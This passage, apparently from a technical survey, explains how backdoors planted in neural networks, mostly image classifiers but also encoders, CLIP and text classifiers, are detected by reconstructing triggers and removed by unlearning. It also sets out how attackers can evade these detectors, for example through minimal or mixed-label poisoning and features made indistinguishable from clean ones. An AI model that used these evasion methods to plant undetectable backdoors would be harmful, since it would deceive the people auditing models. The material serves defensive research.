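A trigger works on nearly every image, so nearly any image can expose the compromised neuron, and ABS needs only one per class. Liu and colleagues applied it to 177 backdoored models. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of test images for every combination of model and trigger except one, a bomb-shaped trigger in a model that locates traffic signs, which worked on 77%. On clean models, the best patterns worked on up to 80% of images, and some of these patterns again looked like antlers. Neural Cleanse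 depends much more on the number of images. For CIFAR-10 triggers covering 6% of the picture, its detection rate was about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class.

ABS assumes that activating a single neuron is enough to set off the backdoor, and that this neuron is among the top-ranked suspects. Shen and colleagues found a TrojAI model in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th, so the searches from the top ten all failed. Over the four rounds, ABS classified an average of 69% of models correctly.

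Another way to exclude false patterns is to specify what a trigger should look like. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined the wrong answers that the ordinary search gives on traffic signs. Some were very large or scattered over the image, and others covered the sign itself. Even correct answers often spread beyond the true trigger. Guo and colleagues kept the classification loss and added four penalties:

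- a penalty on size, for the mask and for any colour left outside it;
- a penalty on scatter, equal to the sum of squared differences between neighbouring entries;
- a penalty that grows if the model can no longer recognise the image's true class once the patch's area is blank, which discourages patches that cover the main object;
- a penalty that grows if the model does not assign the patch, alone on a blank background, to the target class, which discourages irrelevant extra pixels.

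The third penalty is based on the assumption that attackers place triggers in a corner, where they don't hide anything important. All the triggers in the main tests fit this assumption. Guo and colleagues measured the match with an overlap score that is 1 when the reconstructed area coincides with the true one and 0 when the two don't touch. For ten traffic-sign models with white squares, the score averaged 0.77, against 0.52 for Neural Cleanse. For ten models with a small Firefox logo, it averaged 0.50, against 0.37. The improvement on ImageNet was often larger, though not uniform. For a black square of 60 × 60 pixels in the top left corner, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.96, but for the smallest logo in the bottom left, it fell from 0.24 to 0.02.

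TABOR did less well when other researchers tested it on more varied models. Shen and colleagues found that it judged 80% of models correctly in the first TrojAI round, compared with 72% for Neural Cleanse, but only 55% to 60% in the next three rounds. They attribute the errors to false alarms, because a hard search on every clean class finds many small patches made of natural features. Researchers still use the scatter penalty. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies backdoors in pretrained image models, includes a version of Neural Cleanse with a similar penalty on the mask as one of its tests.

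Shen and colleagues dealt with natural features by searching in both directions. If two classes resemble each other, a small patch can turn the first into the second, and another small patch can usually do the reverse. A backdoor from stop signs to speed limits makes only that direction easy. K-Arm therefore divides an arm's score by the score for the reverse pair. This raised its accuracy on the three later TrojAI rounds from about 78% to between 89% and 91%. The scheduling had already brought a larger gain, from about 57% with Neural Cleanse to about 78%. The two-way check could still miss a backdoor if an attacker planted a matching one in the opposite direction, or if the two classes were already easy to confuse.

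### Searching without a mask

The optimisation in Neural Cleanse is also difficult. A patch changes a pixel x by m(u − x), so the mask m and the colour u affect the result only through this product. If a mask entry is close to zero, the colour beneath it receives almost no gradient, and if the colour is close to the original pixel, the mask entry receives almost none. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that this coupling leaves the search stuck at poor solutions.

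They illustrate the problem with a clean CIFAR-10 network and a patch meant to make the network classify aeroplanes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and the patch worked on 66% of images. The slight changes mattered, because the success rate dropped quickly once the researchers had removed all but about 150 of them. Their own search changed 39 pixels, and its patch worked on 83% of images.

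Their method has no mask. Each colour value has one variable b⁺ for brightening and another b⁻ for darkening:

x′ = clip(x + 255 × ½(tanh(b⁺) + 1) − 255 × ½(tanh(b⁻) + 1))

The tanh curve is nearly flat at both ends, where the change to a pixel is close to zero or close to the full range of 255 levels. A variable can therefore settle at "no change" or "maximum change", but it can still move away if that lowers the loss. The method uses separate curves for darkening and brightening because a single curve covering both would be steepest at zero, where most pixels should stay. A penalty on the total change keeps the number of altered pixels low. The result is an additive perturbation, but it can also imitate an opaque patch, because adding 255 levels turns any pixel white.

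On eight pairs of ImageNet classes in a clean model, Neural Cleanse altered more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and succeeded on 42% of images on average. The new search altered 432 to 822 pixels, succeeded on 62%, and took less than half the time.

These smaller patches would directly help an attacker looking for natural triggers, but they might not help a defender. The results come from clean models. Detection requires the patch for a backdoored class to be much smaller than the patches for clean classes, and a better search shrinks both. When Tao and colleagues added their search method to K-Arm and scanned 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by two percentage points from nearly 90%. In two backdoored models they show, the patch for the target class shrank from 381 pixels to 86 and from 616 to 351.

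### One image, or no classes

All these searches use several images because a pattern that changes the model's prediction on one image is usually an adversarial example rather than the trigger. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) needs only one image because it changes the model instead. Its method, SmoothInv, makes 40 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's class probabilities over the copies. The faint alterations that change an ordinary network's prediction seldom work under this noise, but a planted trigger still works up to a reasonable noise level, so the gradient of the averaged model points towards the trigger.

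The search starts with the unmodified image and adjusts it for about 400 steps to raise the averaged probability of the target class. It keeps the L2 norm of the change within a fixed limit and uses no mask or size penalty. Sun and Kolter tested it on four published backdoors, with triggers ranging from a single pixel to a 1,126-pixel polygon, and recovered working patterns that closely resembled the originals.

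Every class has the same size limit, so the defender can't identify the target class from the size of the reconstructed pattern. Sun and Kolter instead add each pattern to other clean images. The pattern for the true target works on these images too, while patterns for other classes rarely do. The defender can reconstruct the trigger from one image but needs a few more to identify the target class.

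An image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use for their own tasks. It has no classes, so the defender has no target class to try. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents DECREE, which searches for the smallest patch that gives different images nearly the same embedding. Such a patch is easy to find in a backdoored encoder, because the attacker trained the encoder to give nearly the same embedding to every image with the trigger. A classifier built on the encoder then receives almost identical input for all of those images and assigns them to the same class.

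## How does the defender decide that a reconstructed trigger is real?

The additive search and the patch search return a pattern for every class or pair of classes, even when the model is clean. One of those patterns is always the smallest, so being the smallest doesn't show that a pattern is a real trigger. A fixed size limit doesn't work either. In the six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, the mask for the target class ranged in size from 12 to 574, because the images, classes and planted triggers all differed. If the defender has no clean model, the obvious approach is to compare each pattern with the others from the same model.

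### Distance from the median

Wang and colleagues measure how far each mask's size is from the median. Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks of sizes 16, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110.

1. The median is 99, halfway between 98 and 100.
2. The distances from the median are 83, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11. The median of these distances is 4, which statisticians call the *median absolute deviation*.
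3. Multiplying 4 by 1.4826 gives 5.93. If the sizes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this constant turns the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation.
4. Dividing each distance by 5.93 gives the *anomaly index*. The mask of size 16 scores 83 / 5.93 = 14.0.

The defender flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The next smallest mask, at 90, has an index of only 1.5.

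The mean and the ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier distorts both. In this example they are 91.6 and 27.1, which gives the small mask a score of 2.8. With ten values, a score calculated this way can never exceed 2.85, however small the mask is. One or two outliers barely change a median. If the mask of 90 also shrank to 16, both small masks would still score 14. But if five of the ten masks had size 16 and the five largest stayed the same, the median would be 58 and each small mask would score only 0.67.

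All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In four of the six, the test flagged only the target class. In the other two, it also flagged clean classes, one in Trojan Square and 23 in the YouTube face model. Wang and colleagues consider these errors tolerable because a small patch can push images into those classes, which the user may want to know.

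Wang and colleagues then tried to make the attack harder to detect. Filling the square with random colours did not affect detection, but enlarging it did. On the traffic signs, the test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because the reconstructed patch grew with the planted one until it was as large as the patches for clean classes. The test failed above 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. When there are more classes, moving every image into one clean class takes a larger patch, so the test can still detect a larger trigger.

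An attacker can also plant many backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. On the traffic signs, detection became very difficult with more than 8 infected classes out of 43. The test still worked with up to 3 of the 10 digits, 24 of the 65 public figures and 375 of the 1,283 YouTube faces infected. These limits are lower than the nearly half of abnormal values that a median can tolerate in principle, because the masks for clean classes vary much more than in the ten-class example, and every additional small mask lowers the median and widens the spread. The reconstructions still worked. In the traffic-sign model, the mask for every infected class remained smaller than the mask for any clean class, and the patches looked like the planted triggers, so a person inspecting them could have noticed the attack.

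### False alarms in models with many classes

The threshold of 2 applies to each class separately, so false alarms are more likely in models with more classes. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. At that rate, a clean model with ten classes would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with forty classes about a 60% chance.

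Other researchers have found similar or higher rates in experiments. When Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks in 2020, it flagged four. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis got a false alarm in 90% of trials on clean models, using forty classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. But the normal distribution is only a rough guide, since it predicts about 29 false flags among 1,283 classes and Wang and colleagues' clean YouTube model had none.

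The test can also fail completely on newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examined 50 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Each had been adapted to a particular set of classes by training a short prompt, and 40 had a backdoor. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. Neural Cleanse also flagged many clean classes. The paper's own detector, which also reconstructs triggers, scored 0.973.

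### Fitting a distribution to the ordinary patterns

Xiang and colleagues designed their 2020 test to control the false-alarm rate for the whole model. Their additive search gives one pattern for each ordered pair of classes, so a model with K classes has K(K − 1) patterns, or 90 for CIFAR-10. The test estimates how the sizes of ordinary patterns are distributed (the *null distribution*) and calculates how likely the most extreme pattern is to have come from that distribution.

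It uses the reciprocal of each size, r = 1/d. The sizes of small patterns are bunched near zero, but their reciprocals lie far out in the right tail of the distribution. In the earlier experiment with a strong chessboard, the reciprocal of the average pattern size is 0.80 for an ordinary pair and 9.9 for a backdoored one. A search that fails and stops at its size limit gives a reciprocal close to zero, which barely affects the result.

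The defender then fits a Gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive numbers with a long right-hand tail, to all but the K − 1 largest reciprocals. If the attacker chose only one target class, at most K − 1 pairs can lead to it, so the remaining (K − 1)² reciprocals should all be ordinary. For CIFAR-10, the defender leaves out 9 reciprocals and fits the curve to the other 81. Leaving out only the largest would not be enough, because even a trigger planted for one source class often works on several others and produces several small patterns.

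Including the suspicious values in the fit would hide the backdoor, because the fitted tail would stretch to cover them. Xiang and colleagues compared fits with and without these values on three groups of 25 backdoored networks. When they fitted the curve to all 90 reciprocals, they detected 12 of the four-pixel backdoors, 11 of the single-source chessboards and 13 of the nine-source chessboards. Leaving out the nine largest reciprocals raised these counts to 23, 23 and 25.

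Leaving them out creates the opposite problem, because some or all of the nine may be ordinary. Suppose someone measures only the 81 shortest people in a group of 90 and treats them as the whole group. The fitted curve would fall off too early, and an ordinary tall person would look like a giant. The defender therefore has to tell the fitting procedure that the data stop at a cut-off c, the smallest of the reciprocals left out. The procedure uses the *conditional* density

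g(r | r < c) = g(r) / G(c)

Here g is the full Gamma density and G(c) is the probability that a value drawn from it lies below c. The defender chooses the two Gamma parameters that make the 81 observed values most likely under this formula. These parameters also define the full curve, including the part of the tail above c.

If r_max is the largest of all the reciprocals, the p-value for the model is

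p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

G(r_max) is the probability that one ordinary reciprocal is no larger than r_max. Raising it to the power K(K − 1) gives the probability that none exceeds r_max, and subtracting the result from 1 gives p, the probability that at least one does. For example, suppose one ordinary reciprocal in a thousand would exceed r_max. With 90 pairs, p = 1 − 0.999⁹⁰ = 0.086, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If only one in ten thousand would exceed it, p is 0.009 and the defender reports a backdoor. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which is only an approximation because many share a class.

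The test raised no false alarms on the 25 clean networks, and changing the threshold made little difference. When Xiang and colleagues relaxed it from 0.05 to 0.2, the test detected 24 of the four-pixel backdoors instead of 23, still without a false alarm. At 0.01 it detected 21. It detected 23 of the chessboard backdoors at all three thresholds. The p-values for the clean networks averaged 0.59. They would average 0.5 if the Gamma distribution fitted perfectly, so using it seems to make the test slightly conservative.

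Adjusting Neural Cleanse did not close the gap. No threshold on its anomaly index could separate networks with single-source chessboard backdoors from clean ones, because their values overlapped too much. Measuring patch size with the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm raised detections from 9 to 14 for four-pixel backdoors and from 4 to 16 for chessboards, but also raised false alarms from 4 to 7 out of 25.

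The Gamma test assumes that there is only one target class. Xiang and colleagues (2022) made ten smaller problems by choosing five CIFAR-10 classes at random for each. A five-class model has 20 class pairs, four for each possible target class, so the test leaves the four largest reciprocals out of the sample it treats as ordinary. With two target classes, up to eight pairs can have abnormally small patterns, and if all eight do, at least four remain in that sample. The test detected all ten models with one backdoor and none of the ten with two. The median test, applied to the same additive patterns, detected six of the models with one backdoor and two of those with two, but wrongly flagged three of the ten clean models.

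### Testing one class at a time

Comparing classes doesn't work when there are only two, as in a model that decides whether a patient has a disease. Two masks are always equally far from their median, so both have an anomaly index of 0.67 however different they are. The Gamma test would require fitting a two-parameter curve to a single value.

In 2022, Xiang and colleagues proposed *expected transferability* (ET), a statistic that needs no other class for comparison. It measures how often a perturbation made for one image also fools the model on another image of the same class. To test whether class B is a target in a model with classes A and B, the defender uses clean images of class A.

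1. Take one image and search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model assign it to B.
2. Add this perturbation to each of the other images, and record which of them the model now assigns to B.
3. Repeat the first two steps from new random starting points until four searches in a row add no new image to the record.
4. Calculate the share of the other images in the record.
5. Do the same for every image of class A, and average the shares.

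In a clean model, the perturbation is an ordinary adversarial example and rarely works on other images. In a backdoored model, it probably contains part of the trigger, which works on most of them. The defender reports a backdoor if the perturbations work, on average, on more than half of the other images.

This threshold comes from a short calculation. Draw two images, X and Y, at random from class A. There are four possibilities: each image's perturbation also fools the model on the other, neither does, only X's does, or only Y's does. Call the probability of mutual transfer P_MT and the probability of no transfer P_NT. The two one-way cases have the same probability, q, because it makes no difference which image is called X. The four probabilities add up to 1, so

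q = (1 − P_MT − P_NT) / 2

ET is the probability that X's perturbation works on Y. That happens with mutual transfer or with one-way transfer from X to Y:

ET = P_MT + q = 1/2 + (P_MT − P_NT) / 2

Suppose 80% of pairs in a clean model have no transfer and 5% have mutual transfer. Then ET is 0.5 + (0.05 − 0.80)/2 = 0.125. If a backdoor raises the share with mutual transfer to 90% and lowers the share with no transfer to 4%, ET is 0.5 + (0.90 − 0.04)/2 = 0.93. ET exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer, regardless of image size or network design.

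The equation holds for every classifier, but it doesn't prove that clean classes stay below 1/2. If a flat boundary separated the two classes, ET would be exactly 1/2, because every image's shortest route across would run in the same direction, and for any two images only the more distant one's perturbation would also work on the other. Deep networks have curved boundaries, and the shortest routes from different images usually point in different directions. Xiang and colleagues prove that a clean class cannot exceed 1/2 in a simplified two-class problem. For real networks they rely on experimental evidence, including the finding that a perturbation that works on two images usually has to be larger than the one either image needs alone.

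The main test used 45 two-class problems made from CIFAR-10 and 20 from each of five other image datasets. In many of the backdoored models, both classes were targets. Xiang and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if it identified every target class. The defender had twenty clean images per class and used the threshold of 1/2 throughout.

| Search used | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
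|---|---|---|
| Additive perturbation | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patch replacement | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

A threshold on mask size could also separate target classes from clean ones within a single image collection, but the right threshold differed between collections. Masks were generally larger on 96 × 96 pixel images, for example, than on 32 × 32 pixel images. A defender could not have known where to set the threshold without example models to calibrate it.

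Xiang and colleagues attribute the missed backdoors mainly to failed reconstructions. In one example, the reconstructed pattern had no visible relation to the planted trigger, so it did not transfer to other images. This can happen because each search starts from a single image, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation for one image can be smaller than the trigger. The researchers suggest that the patches in the 14 false alarms reproduced a distinctive natural feature of the class.

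The method extends to more classes if the defender treats all classes except the suspected target as one. On the five-class problems, it was correct for all thirty models, including the ten with two backdoors. Tests on three full image collections used one model for each number of backdoors. With one to three backdoors, each model's highest ET was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 in the clean models. The worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of classes, but the defender can reduce it by using fewer images per class, and one was enough for CIFAR-100.

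### Weak triggers and distinctive classes

Natural features also cause errors in the tests based on size. These tests work if the trigger contributes much more to a small pattern than natural features do. The trigger's contribution may be small if the attacker poisons very few images, even though the attack succeeds. A clean class that looks very different from the others may also allow a small pattern through its natural features alone.

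The earlier three-pixel model illustrates both cases. The smallest pattern that raises a class's score by 6 points has length 6/‖w‖, where w is the list of weights in that score. Suppose the target class has natural weights of length 3 and, at right angles to them, trigger weights of length 10. Together the weights have length 10.4, so the pattern has length 0.57. If weaker poisoning gave trigger weights of length 2, the pattern would have length 1.66. A clean class with unusually strong natural weights, of length 5, needs a pattern of length only 1.2, so it would look more suspicious than the real target.

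Lowering the detection threshold would flag the clean class first. *Class subspace orthogonalization*, a method by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, avoids this problem by keeping the search away from a class's natural features. In the example, it finds a working pattern of length 6/2 = 3 for the target class and none for the clean class. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear classifier, assuming that a clean class's weights are a combination of that class's training examples. A search at right angles to all of those examples then can't raise the clean class's score, but it can still raise the target's score through the trigger.

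In a deep network, natural features do not occupy a few known pixels. The method therefore works with the network's internal features, the numbers that its last convolutional layer computes from an image. From about ten clean images of each class, it learns which features are natural to the class. It gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the network recognises the class from the weighted features and fails to recognise it from what is left over. It then adds a penalty to the search:

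C_t(x′) = mean over clean images z of class t of max(0, cos(S(x′), v_t × S(z)))

S gives an image's internal features, v_t holds the weights for class t, and x′ is an image with the candidate trigger. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. So the penalty is high when the candidate trigger makes an image's features resemble the natural features of the suspected class.

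Replacing negative values with zero prevents the search from improving its score by pushing the image away from the class's features instead of merely avoiding them. Without this step, detection of one patch backdoor fell from 96% to 70%.

### How much the correction helps

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to Neural Cleanse, to the additive pair search and to MMBD, a maximum-margin detector. MMBD searches for any input, however meaningless, that gives one class the largest possible lead over the runner-up, and flags a class whose lead is unusually large. It does this without placing a trigger on clean images.

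To make detection difficult, they poisoned as few training images as they could while keeping the attack success rate around 90% or higher. With a 3 × 3 pixel patch on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the training set (50 images) gave a success rate of 99.92% when the other nine classes were all sources.

A *mixed-label* attack was also tested for triggers meant to work on only some source classes. It adds the trigger to images from the remaining classes but keeps their correct labels. For a patch with a single source class, the trigger then caused the model to classify 25% of images from unintended classes as the target, down from 54%.

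The table gives the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10, without the penalty and then with it. Each figure comes from 50 trials, five on each of ten models. A result on a backdoored model counted as correct only if the detector also named the right target class.

| Detector | Clean models | Patch, nine source classes | Patch, one source class | Patch, one source, mixed labels | Chessboard, one source, mixed labels |
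|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 → 70 | 90 → 100 | 94 → 90 | 48 → 66 | 42 → 54 |
| Additive pair search | 62 → 72 | 0 → 54 | 10 → 12 | 12 → 16 | 90 → 100 |
| MMBD | 86 → 96 | 82 → 92 | 66 → 96 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 66 |

The penalty improved detection in most cases, and MMBD gained the most. It helped much less with Neural Cleanse's false alarms. Their rate stayed at about 30% on CIFAR-10, and fell from 38% to 26% on traffic signs and from 90% to 72% on the forty TinyImageNet classes, which is still far too high for practical use. Without the penalty, the pair search wrongly flagged clean models in 38% of trials, although it had flagged none of the 25 in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different networks, so a low false-alarm rate on one design may not carry over to another.

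Weak poisoning explains many of the remaining misses. For a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the image, when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training set, MMBD detected none of the backdoors without the penalty and 36% with it. At 10% poisoning, it detected 66% without the penalty and 88% with it. An attacker therefore has a reason to poison no more images than the attack needs. Adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger also helps the attacker avoid detection. As their share of the training set rose from zero to 0.3%, the corrected MMBD's detection rate for the single-source patch fell from 96% to 46%, while the attack success rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

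An attacker who knows about the correction might build the trigger from the target class's own features, so that the penalty suppresses the trigger too. Reconstruction gave acceptable results in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, but Reese and colleagues list triggers that resemble benign patterns among its known difficulties. Yang and colleagues tested such a trigger with "dog" as the target class, blending random pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images at strengths from 20% to 80%. The corrected MMBD still detected the backdoor in every trial at strengths up to 50%, and in 90% of trials at 80%, where the dog's features were plainly visible. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to language models, describes this robustness as somewhat surprising.

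A different attack was harder to detect. An attacker who controls training can add a second objective that makes the internal features of triggered images indistinguishable from those of clean ones. MMBD alone detected none of these backdoors, and adding the penalty raised this to 40%.

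## How is a model retrained to ignore the reconstructed trigger?

The most direct way to repair the model is to reverse the poisoning, which is called *unlearning*. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and briefly trains the model on them. Training determines which weights change, whereas in pruning the defender chooses which neurons to switch off.

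Wang and colleagues used the following recipe in Neural Cleanse.

1. Take a clean sample of 10% of the original training images.
2. Put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the sample, without changing any labels.
3. Train the model on the whole sample for one epoch, meaning a single pass through it.

For the traffic signs, the sample has about 3,500 images, about 700 of which carry the trigger. A stop sign with the reconstructed patch keeps the label "stop". The other images are included to preserve clean accuracy.

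The three-pixel model from the additive search shows why the trigger has to be in the training images. The target class's score was a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (1, 1, 10), and the weight of 10 was the backdoor. Suppose the third pixel is zero in every clean image. With the usual classification loss, one training step changes the weight on pixel i by

Δwᵢ = −η × (p_t − 1[y = t]) × xᵢ

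where η is the step size, y is the correct label and p_t is the model's probability for the target class. On a clean image, x₃ is zero, so the weight of 10 stays as it is however long the training lasts. On an image with the trigger, x₃ is positive and p_t is close to 1 although the correct label is another class, so each step lowers the weight. In a deep network, clean images and triggers share many weights, so training on clean images can disturb a backdoor by accident, but nothing pushes it in that direction.

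### What the reconstruction contributes

Wang and colleagues compared the recipe with two controls, one that used the attacker's real trigger instead of the reconstructed one and another that retrained on clean images alone. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the last column shows clean accuracy before and after unlearning with the reconstructed trigger.

| Model | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only | Clean accuracy |
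|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 | 98.54 → 97.69 |
| Traffic signs | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 | 96.51 → 92.91 |
| Faces from YouTube | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 | 97.50 → 97.90 |
| Faces of public figures | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 | 95.69 → 97.38 |
| Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 70.80 → 79.20 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71.40 → 78.80 |

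Retraining with the reconstructed trigger worked nearly as well as retraining with the real one, with the largest differences on the two ordinary face models. The biggest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, on the traffic signs. Retraining that model on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and using the real trigger lowered it by 6.5, so the loss probably comes from the brief retraining rather than from flaws in the reconstruction. For the public figures, the researchers used the whole training set because it was small.

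Retraining on clean images barely affected the backdoors in the four models with poisoned training data, but it nearly removed those in the two Trojan Attack models. Wang and colleagues argue that a little ordinary training can reset the few neurons that Trojan Attack adjusts, but that poisoning is harder to undo because it shapes the weights in every layer while the network is learning its task. Retraining also raised the Trojan Attack models' accuracy, which the attack had reduced from the original model's 77.2%.

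Given this control, the Trojan results aren't good evidence that a poor copy of the trigger is enough for unlearning, even though unlearning succeeded with poor copies on both models. Retraining on clean images alone had already removed the Trojan Watermark backdoor, and on Trojan Square the reconstructed patch accounts for only about the last seven points of the drop in attack success. The evidence for reconstruction comes from the four poisoned models, where the copies were much closer to the real triggers.

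The results depended little on the size of the sample or the share of images with the trigger. Unlearning took between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation needed to train from scratch. The sample came from the original training data, which a post-training defender doesn't have, but most of the later methods below work with separate clean images.

### Several triggers, or an unknown target

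Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares as triggers for one traffic-sign class, each with an attack success rate above 90%. A single search found only one of them, so one round of unlearning would leave the others working. Once retraining has disabled that trigger, a new search has to find another. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. Each round must therefore have weakened triggers it didn't reconstruct, perhaps because the network used some of the same weights to recognise all the squares. The same procedure brought the success rate of every trigger below 1% on the digits, 5% on the YouTube faces and 4% on the public figures.

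When too many classes are infected for the median test to work, the defender can train the model to unlearn the patches for all classes without deciding which are real. When Wang and colleagues infected all 43 traffic-sign classes, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Unlearning a patch for a clean class seems fairly harmless. In the two face models where the median test wrongly flagged clean classes, unlearning the patches for those classes reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

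### Unlearning a whole range of triggers

One backdoor can have many alternative triggers. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a backdoor with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and repeatedly reconstructed the trigger from different random starting points. The reconstructed triggers varied widely, and many had a higher attack success rate than the original. A model retrained to ignore only one of them may still respond to the attacker's trigger.

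Qiao and colleagues therefore train a second network, a *generator*, that turns random numbers into triggers. For a suspected target class, it minimises

max(0, τ − p_t) − α × H

Here p_t is the suspect model's probability for the target class when an image carries a generated trigger, τ is the probability the triggers should reach (0.9, for example), and H is an estimate of the triggers' entropy, a measure of their variety. The first term is zero once p_t reaches τ. The second rewards variety, and if α is too small, the generator produces only a few patterns. During unlearning, the defender draws fresh triggers from the generator and adds them to clean images with correct labels.

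They tested this on 51 black-and-white patches, which represent all 512 possible patches if rotations, reflections and colour inversions are counted as the same. Before repair, the attacks succeeded on 92.3% to 99.8% of images. Unlearning with a range of triggers reduced the success rate to 3.4% on average and 5.9% at worst. With one reconstructed trigger, the rate after unlearning ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. Retraining with the attacker's own patch reduced it to 2.4% on average, so the failures came from relying on a single reconstruction, not from the retraining step. One of the planted patches was a checkerboard, and the network also responded to its inverse, with black and white exchanged, so no single patch can represent both.

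The single-trigger method in this comparison was a simplified version of the search in Neural Cleanse, so the 51.4% figure doesn't apply directly to the original. The defence also had generous conditions, since it was given the trigger's approximate size and 8,000 clean images.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, took over the generator but changed the unlearning. Their method, BAERASER, tries every class as the target and keeps the generated triggers whose success rate passes a threshold, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class. It then uses *gradient ascent*, which raises the loss for the attacker's label instead of lowering the loss for the correct one. Training minimises

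a × [loss(clean images, correct labels) − loss(triggered images, target label)] + b × Σₖ ωₖ |θₖ − θₖ⁰|

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on triggered images, which pushes them out of the target class. That loss can grow without limit, so raising it can also wreck the rest of the model. The final sum limits this damage by penalising changes to the weights. θₖ is the current value of a weight, θₖ⁰ is its value before the repair, and ωₖ measures how strongly the loss on clean images depends on it. Weights that matter little for clean images can therefore change freely.

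Liu and colleagues tested BAERASER on CIFAR-10 against three attacks, each with three trigger sizes. It reduced the average attack success rate from 99.26% to 8.18%, while retraining with the generated triggers and correct labels reduced it only to 45.49%. The two methods performed similarly against ordinary poisoning with a patch, but BAERASER did much better against Trojan Attack and IMC, an attack that combines a backdoor with adversarial examples.

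However, the repair lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.92% to 74.71%, compared with losses of less than a point on digits and clothing. Adjusting the balance between a and b improved either accuracy or backdoor removal but worsened the other. In one Trojan Attack model, a weak penalty gave an attack success rate of 4.36% and an accuracy of 62.81%, and a strong one gave 30.39% and 75.63%. The main tests used clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. BAERASER still worked with 1%, or 500 images, though less well.

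### When the trigger moves to another class

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) derive a further weakness of gradient ascent from the loss. Suppose a backdoored model, given a stop sign with the trigger, assigns a probability of 0.90 to "speed limit", 0.07 to "yield" and 0.03 to "stop". The table shows how one training step changes each class's score, in units of the step size.

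| Class | Raise the loss for "speed limit" | Lower the loss for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Yield | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Stop | +0.03 | +0.97 |

Gradient ascent moves support from the attacker's class to the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model considers "yield" more probable than "stop" for a triggered stop sign, "yield" gains more, and the model may end up classifying the sign as a yield sign. The attack success rate would be zero, but the trigger would still cause an error. Chapagain and colleagues call this *trigger shifting*. Liu and colleagues show examples in which BAERASER returned triggered images to their correct classes, but their tables report only attack success and clean accuracy, so we can't tell from them how often shifting occurred. Neural Cleanse is less prone to this problem because it trains the model towards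 the correct label.

Chapagain and colleagues' own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. They developed it for text classifiers. One of a pair of inputs might be the film review "A cinematic disaster", and the other the same review with the meaningless trigger "cf" at the end. If p and q are the model's probabilities for the two versions, and h and h′ are its internal features, training minimises

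loss on clean texts + [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + 0.1 × (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ⁰‖²

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(p‖q) is at most ε for a training pair, the trigger can't shift the probability of any class by more than √(ε/2) for that pair. With ε = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The guarantee does not extend to triggers or texts outside the training pairs. The term after the KL divergence aligns the internal features, and the last term keeps the weights θ close to their values θ⁰ before the repair.

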